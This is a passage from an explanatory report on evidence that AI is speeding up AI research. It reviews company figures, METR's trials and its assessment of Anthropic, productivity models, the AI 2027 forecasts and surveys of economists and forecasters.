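The figure also doesn't give the overall speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times, but Claude also helps with most of the other tasks.

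OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents run. In mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person worked. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total.

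OpenAI researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, though they also had far more computing power than in 2025. Agents' success rates, as judged by an AI classifier, generally rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. Researchers now post fewer questions in a main internal support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. These changes may be better evidence that AI really helps, because they don't depend on people estimating their own productivity. OpenAI does not say how much faster its AI is improving as a result, and expects the overall pace to lag behind the measures it published.

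### Running experiments and choosing them

Both companies say that people still decide what to research, and Anthropic's tests suggest why. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic points out that the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, but the comparison with people on the same code is fair.

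In a harder test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. Failures of this kind would slow a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research if there were too few chips for large experiments.

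Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement, which was improving quickly but was still well below that of researchers when they chose well. For 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher made a bad choice, it showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, rated the suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researchers had chosen well, the judging model rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

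### What developers' trials found

A company can count code and tasks automatically, but measuring how much AI speeds people up requires knowing how long the same work would have taken without it. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure this. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

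The slowdown finding is now out of date, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker and some of the programmers had little practice with them. According to Kwa (2026), who works at METR, the organization later wanted to repeat the trial but could not make a fair comparison because developers had become so unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become useful, but it also removed the best way to measure how useful. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers estimated that AI made them about twice as fast.

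The trial's more lasting result is that people misjudge their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated by the same proportion as the programmers in the trial, the true figure would be about 2.7 times, but nobody knows whether people who use AI all day make a similar error. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report from February, had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

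Benchmarks can mislead in the same direction. SWE-bench, a standard test of programming, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a bug report, and counts the model's fix as a success if the project's own tests pass. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of such projects would reject many of the fixes that pass. Tests check whether code works, but maintainers also want code that other people can understand and build on. A model can score almost perfectly and still leave a lot of work for the people who check and rewrite its fixes.

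That gap may have narrowed since. Many of Anthropic's staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by June 2026, though not all agreed. By then human review had become a bottleneck, and Anthropic had Claude check every change as well. Anthropic tested this review on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

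### From eight times the code to faster research

With no trial available, Kwa tried to work out researchers' speed from Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. In the simplest version,

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

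so eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

The answer barely depends on how well code can replace other research work, which σ, the elasticity of substitution, describes:

| σ | Code written per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
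| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When code is a poor substitute, researchers spend the time they save on other things, so they must code extremely fast to produce eight times as much. When it is a good substitute, they code for most of the day, and their hourly output rises less. The two effects almost cancel, but only because the increase is close to eightfold. For the 45-fold increase in the third quarter, the same formulas give a speedup ranging from 3.7 times at a σ of 0.5 to 12 times at a σ of 2.

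Kwa then lowers his estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI also writes longer code. In METR's trial, programmers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If the same is true at Anthropic, the researchers' speed-up is only about two. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then eight times, while AI was already writing most of it. Researchers may also produce code they don't need because writing it has become easy and fun. He settles on about 2.5, and notes that any help with tasks other than coding would raise it.

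To estimate how much research speeds up when researchers work faster, Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45. If researchers work 2.8 times as fast, research moves about 1.8 times as fast. Researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research.

### How much of AI progress is software

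The effect on AI as a whole also depends on how much of its progress comes from better software. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that software efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that the same capability takes a sixth of the computing power a year later. Epoch AI explains that they put models on a common scale of capability, compared their scores with the computing power used to train them, and attributed to software any improvement that extra computing power didn't explain.

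The sixfold estimate is about twice the older estimate of 2.8-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the new estimate raises software's share of the growth in effective compute from 43% to about 56%. Kwa's estimate of a 1.8-times speedup in research then implies a speedup of about 1.4 times in AI progress as a whole.

Software's share may be larger still. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶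 operations, and many with far fewer.

These much more capable models therefore used less than five times as much computing power as GPT-4 did in 2023. If computing power had grown fourfold each year, they would have used about 90 times as much by mid-2026. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may need few chips to train each finished model but a great many for the research into how to train it.

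Estimates like sixfold can also overstate software's contribution, because some methods work better with more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% at a small scale and makes training four times as efficient at a large one. Most of the fourfold gain then depends on larger training runs. A company that compares its methods every few months, at nearly the same scale, avoids most of this error. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress this way, and wants them to publish the results.

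### Twice the pace at Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tried to measure the speed-up of AI progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there, from mid-August to late October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment beyond free use of Claude. But Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and its chief executive was urging the industry to slow down. Evidence of fast progress could help both the share sale and the case for a slowdown.

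Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

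The estimate also relies on recent internal models that outsiders can't use, which raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's released models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change of pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, though it thinks factors other than AI played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now twice as fast and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it 1.8 times as fast. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, the lower estimate, AI alone makes it about 1.3 times as fast. These numbers come largely from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that they are a good guide to messier work.

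Anthropic's own estimates rose during the year. When it released Mythos Preview in April, it said the speed-up from AI was "well short" of a doubling. In August it said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was consistent with that estimate but less informative than "about two" would have been.

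| Date in 2026 | Estimated speed-up | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | "Well short" of 2 | AI progress at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| July | 1.8 | Research at Anthropic, from lines of code | Kwa |
| August | 1.97 | One indicator in Anthropic's private report | Brinsa |
| September | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate with Opus 5.5 | Mowshowitz |
| November | 1.9 | Scores of Anthropic's models | METR |
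| November | 1.4 | Scores of all developers' models | METR |

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company meets when capabilities progress twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Early in November the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

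Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for the pace of AI progress to double. Software supplies only part of that progress, so it would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers supply only about half of what software research needs, so their speed-up would have to be roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find at the faster pace, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. She means that researchers would get ten days' work done each day, which is more than a team of ten could manage, because people in a team have to wait for one another. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

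Kwa's estimate for the second quarter was about 2.5. Researchers may have sped up fourfold in a few months, but an error in one of the calculations, or a smaller contribution from AI to the acceleration than METR thinks, is at least as likely. Kaplan's claim would shrink the gap a little, because if software supplies 80% of AI progress, it has to improve only 2.25 times as fast to double the total, and the squared figure is about five.

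### Whether the loop could keep going by itself

Anthropic's progress could double even if the feedback loop can't sustain itself, because the company is also adding people and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduce for METR, considers a company whose outside inputs have stopped growing, where AI alone keeps progress accelerating only if the strength of the loop is above 1.

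The equation from Chan and colleagues gives the same test in a form that the company figures can fill in, very roughly. Suppose that 1% better software adds ε% (epsilon) to effective research labour. Under full automation ε is 1, and until then it is usually lower. Progress accelerates without outside help if

ε × *r* > 1

With their *r* of 1.39, ε has to be above 0.72.

Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of about fourfold in March 2026 and 12-fold in November. The value of ε depends on how much software improved over those eight months. The value of *r* is also uncertain, and a shortage of chips for experiments could cut it to about a third.

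| Software improvement in eight months | ε | Strength of the loop if *r* is 1.39 | If *r* is 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (six times a year) | 0.92 | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| 11-fold (twice that pace) | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

Only one of the four results is above 1, and it assumes that software improved at its old pace, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that progress had doubled. The lowest result is close to Naam's view that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. The 0.64 better supports the view of Chan and colleagues that newer systems are probably getting close. The inputs are too poor to choose between these views, because the two staff figures come from different questions and people are bad at judging their own speed. If the staff exaggerated more in November than in March, every number in the table is too high.

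According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even Anthropic might not notice when it crosses the threshold, because its progress will look much the same just before and just after, as long as it keeps hiring people and buying chips.

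## What forecasters expect after AI research is automated

Few surveys have asked what would follow if AI did most AI research, and the most direct one had 18 participants.

### Would the pace triple?

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters. The two organizations asked them whether effective compute would grow by at least the same factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, AI would make as much progress every four months as it had in an average year of that earlier period.

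If effective compute normally grows elevenfold a year, it grows about 1,300-fold in three years. To meet this condition, it would have to grow that much every year for two years, starting no later than January 2027. If companies kept increasing training compute fourfold a year, better software would have to contribute a further 330-fold increase each year, compared with its usual 2.8-fold.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought the most likely cause was better methods for improving a model after its main training, and that chips were unlikely to be the cause.

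METR then asked the participants to suppose that AI had reached certain levels of research ability. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the experts gave a tripling a median probability of 20.5%, and the superforecasters gave it 18%. A better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, made little difference to the forecasts because many participants already expected one by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI forecasters thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

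METR concluded that seeing whether AI can do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But when forecasters assumed that AI could outdo people at month-long research projects, the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of a tripling in the pace of progress rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' rose by only half a point. The experts may have already expected AI to pass this test, or thought that passing it mattered little. The superforecasters' figures would be consistent with about a 44% chance of AI passing and no chance of a tripling otherwise, since 44% of 18% is 8%. Even if AI passed, both groups put the odds at about four to one against a tripling.

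With eight experts, the median is halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can shift if one person changes their mind. Only one of the eight had a doctorate in computer science. On several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

### The same acceleration, different consequences

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about society than about AI. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was under 0.5%.

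The two groups' estimates remained far apart even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but doubling 18% gives 36%, while doubling 0.5% gives only 1%.

The participants' written explanations show why. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because they expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention.

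Energy use is a demanding test of whether AI has transformed society. Doubling consumption in a year would require building roughly as many power stations and power lines as the world now has, and AI could upend science and office work long before that. The superforecasters' tiny figures are therefore good evidence that they don't expect an industrial explosion within a year, but weaker evidence that they expect AI to change little.

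### What AI researchers think of the argument

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about a version of Good's argument, which says that once AI does nearly all research, technological progress will become more than ten times as fast within five years. Grace and colleagues report the median answers to this question and to others about what would follow high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

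| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the argument broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people in all professions 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Between 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their date for HLMI 14 years earlier but hardly changed their minds about what would happen next. ChatGPT apparently led many of them to expect human-level AI sooner, but not to expect an explosion after it. A small shift on the first question would not show up, however, because respondents chose from bands about 20 points wide and only about 300 answered it in 2023.

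Grace and her co-authors conclude that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability. The surveyed researchers also thought fast technological progress was more likely than vastly superior AI at both dates. They may have expected enormous numbers of AI workers to speed up progress even if none was much smarter than a person.

### How *AI 2027* works

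The best-known forecast that includes the feedback loop is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story published on 3 April 2025. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its research. In the story, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. There are two endings, one in which the race between companies and countries continues and one in which they slow down. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

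Many readers took the title as the authors' central estimate. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland explains that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By the time they published, 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median because the possible dates extend much further into the future than into the past. For example, someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 12% can still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029.

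The calculation behind the story has two parts. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimates when the first superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. One of its methods extends METR's time horizon until AI can do the hardest coding work. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* goes on from there to superintelligence, with two milestones on the way:

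- **Superhuman AI researcher:** does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is vastly better than the best human. Its lead over the superhuman researcher is twice the superhuman researcher's lead over an automated version of a typical researcher at an AI company.

The authors estimate how long people would need for each step without AI's help, then divide that by how much AI speeds up research at that stage. To use invented numbers, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes research ten times as fast. If the next step would take people 20 years, but AI by then speeds up research 100 times, it takes about two and a half months. Decades of work can therefore fit into 2027, but the result is fragile. With a speed-up of 20 instead of 100, the second step alone would take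 a year.

### From time horizons to coding speed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, which the authors run, replaced this model with one that also used time horizons at first. But nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways of estimating when AI companies will reach the "automated coder", the point at which a company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

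Their favourite method extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. They assume that if AI makes engineers *u* times as fast, the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows the results for other inputs that the authors discuss.

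| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | April 2030 |

The speed-up of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on METR's trials with developers. The doubling time is harder to estimate. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that the speed-up went from 1.25 to 4 in about seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it again out of deference to colleagues.

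Subtracting 1 makes the method very sensitive to small errors in the starting figure. If the earlier speed-up was really 1.5, the gain grew sixfold rather than twelvefold, doubling every 2.7 months. The earlier survey also covered only some of Claude Code's heaviest users at Anthropic and gave a median, while the later figure is a geometric mean.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results. The agreement is less striking because he chose all the inputs, and the authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already believed.

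### How the authors have revised their dates

The authors moved their estimates later during 2025 and earlier again during 2026. The April figure below comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the others come from the group's reviews of its predictions and its later updates.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario | Superhuman coder | March 2027 |
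| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| February 2026 | Lifland | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |

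The last two rows concern a harder milestone than the rows above them, so the shift in 2026 is larger than the dates suggest. In August the authors also decided that all their forecasts would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until then their documents had implied that they allowed for government intervention and other deliberate delays, though some of them had not. Anyone who expects governments to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates than the authors now give.

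The November revision came mostly from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI is making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a level the scenario reaches five months later. Their August model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, their most aggressive.

They then kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 by November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrives by February 2027. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this implies slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

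The filtered simulations deserve less trust than the simple extrapolations. The authors keep only a few unusual runs, which selects for extreme settings, but the true explanation may be something their model leaves out. They looked for the reason the model had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. The filter also treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR gave a wide range for the acceleration behind it. Because that measurement is so uncertain, someone who had thought a speed-up of 1.7 very unlikely should settle on a lower figure.

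Other forecasters reacted to the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but also has a section on the many people who remain sceptical. Much of this shift in forecasts is based on one company's confidential dataset, so the new forecasts do not independently confirm one another.

### How the early predictions held up

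Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. By August, with more data and without some of the oldest predictions, they put it at 70% to 90%.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
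| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |

AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, but it chose a lower figure than the 75% that a simple average of them would have given in February. It did so because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it considers less informative than what AI can do. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also discloses an error in the time-horizon graph the project originally published. Progress ran at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the project's model had implied.

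If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This estimate assumes that the rest of the scenario is right, including the intelligence explosion. The scenario's predictions for 2025 were mostly that revenue, computing power and benchmark scores would keep growing, and a forecaster who expected no explosion could have made many of them.

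The scenario's prediction that bears most directly on the feedback loop is that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In February the authors judged that actual progress was well behind this prediction, partly because they had concluded that AI helped less in early 2025 than they had thought. By November they judged that it was ahead. If METR's estimate is roughly right, this is the scenario's most impressive correct prediction so far, but it covers only the start of the acceleration. Nothing in the record yet tests the claim that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

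### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a very different forecast in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. Their use of "normal" includes "even transformative, general-purpose technologies".

They separate stages that forecasts of AI tend to merge. In slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example of each:

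1. **Invention** produces new methods and abilities, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation** turns these into products, such as a code editor with AI built in.
3. **Early adoption** is when people start to use the products, for instance to make simple apps for themselves.
4. **Adaptation** is when people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of them. Software might become extremely personalised, for example.

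Each stage has its own speed. A company can train a better model in months, but a hospital has to test it, train staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where errors are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. Electric motors are the classic precedent. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came decades later, when they redesigned factories around many small motors.

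Narayanan and Kapoor therefore give little weight to benchmarks and exams as evidence of economic effects. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers spend most of their time on work the exam doesn't test. They also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", and they expect existing institutions to be able to keep people in control. They mainly advise governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society resilient to accidents and misuse.

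Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology does not require AI to stop improving. Interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, but they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had moved towards their view because of GPT-5 might not quite have understood it. Faster progress in models is therefore weak evidence against their view. Better evidence would be hospitals, courts and factories reorganising around AI within a few years.

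*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects to their inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual. It grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. The objection is fair, because the early effects of a slow technology and an accelerating one can look the same, as Solomonoff's toy model showed.

The argument from adoption is also weakest for AI research, and much stronger for medicine, law and construction. AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish it, they don't need a regulator's permission to let it write their code, and their engineers have strong reasons to learn how to use it. Adoption at these companies has taken months. Narayanan's case against an acceleration there therefore depends on his separate argument that people will remain the bottleneck in research.

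### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Unlike the forecast in *AI 2027*, theirs doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. They argue that even if AI improved at half its present rate, its contribution to research could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within a decade. A millionfold in ten years is about fourfold a year, so they assume that, at the present rate, the amount of research AI can do would grow about sixteenfold a year.

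Making a century of progress in a decade requires only a tenfold speedup. That leaves ample room for duplicated work and harder problems, but less for experiments that take years, such as drug trials.

MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mostly on the decisions that such a decade would force on people, about issues such as new weapons of mass destruction, governments that use AI to hold on to power, races for resources in space, and what people would owe to digital minds. They argue that society can't leave all of these to a future superintelligence, because some would come up before it exists or require earlier preparation.

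Their forecast and that of Narayanan and Kapoor could both hold if inventions pile up much faster than institutions adopt them. For example, AI might design a hundred promising drugs in a year, but doctors might not prescribe any of them for a decade. That would be an explosion in technology with disappointing economic results.

Slow adoption protects against some dangers better than others. If employers take 20 years to reorganise their work around AI, their staff have 20 years to adjust. But a new weapon needs only one group willing to build and use it, however slowly hospitals and courts adopt AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse's worries about destructive technology would therefore apply even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right about slow adoption in nearly every industry.

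### What economists expect from rapid progress

If inventions did reach the economy quickly, economic growth would show it. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy. The AI experts were about evenly divided between company staff and policy researchers.

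Participants first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, which is much like the one in LEAP's first round, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them today, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and the superforecasters 12.6%. Participants then forecast annual GDP growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true.

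| Group | Growth 2045–49, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, if rapid | Range for 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The figures are medians, and the ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th. The economy doubles in 20 years at 3.5% annual growth, in a little over 13 at 5.3%, and in 28 at 2.5%. The American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, so the median economist expects machines that outperform people at most things to bring slightly less growth than the post-war boom. The labour market would change more. If progress is rapid, the economists expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now. The paper attributes roughly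 half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

The contrast with MacAskill and Moorhouse is clearest for total factor productivity, the part of growth that more workers and equipment can't explain, which economists usually use as a proxy for technology. It now grows by about 1% a year, and would grow by about 10% if technology advanced ten times as fast and productivity kept pace. In the rapid scenario, no group's median forecast was above 2.5%, even for the late 2040s.

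To explain their caution, the economists most often pointed, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned trade wars, climate change, an ageing population, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought rapid progress could itself slow growth by causing social unrest or putting many people out of work.

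The comparison with electricity is reasonable for the late 2020s but harder to defend for the late 2040s. By then companies would have had at least 15 years with machines that match people's abilities at no greater cost and that, unlike electricity, could design the factories that use them. But no advanced economy has grown by 10% a year for long, and forecasters who stay close to past growth rates have usually done well.

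Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and less often cited than those who did not, though weighting the answers to correct for experience and region made little difference to the results. The experts answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research appeared.

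The Forecasting Research Institute got similar results at the end of 2025, when it surveyed the LEAP panel about what they expect from AI that improves AI. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the value of top AI companies per employee to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by 2040. That is growth of about 7% a year followed by about 5%, slower than an investor would expect from an intelligence explosion. Yet the median expert also gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer employees would each have reported a value of $10 billion. Perhaps the experts expected AI to let a few tiny companies grow very fast without changing the large ones much.

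Karger and his co-authors also found that the experts' disagreement about the economy is mostly about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less about how soon such AI will arrive. Similarly, in the much smaller METR pilot, the two groups remained as far apart as before when they assumed a threefold acceleration.

However, the rapid scenario describes AI only as it would be in 2030. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth for the late 2040s may assume that AI stays near its 2030 level, while an AI expert who forecasts 9% may assume 15 more years of accelerating progress. Their answers would look like a disagreement about economics, although they might disagree about whether an intelligence explosion follows. To tell these disagreements apart, a survey would have to specify how capable AI is in 2045 as well as in 2030.

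## How surveys and trend forecasts compare with what happened

Some forecasts of AI progress can already be checked against what happened. LEAP's spring 2026 round offers the most direct comparison between judgement and trend extrapolation, because its panel predicted METR's time horizon, the same measure that trend forecasters extrapolate.
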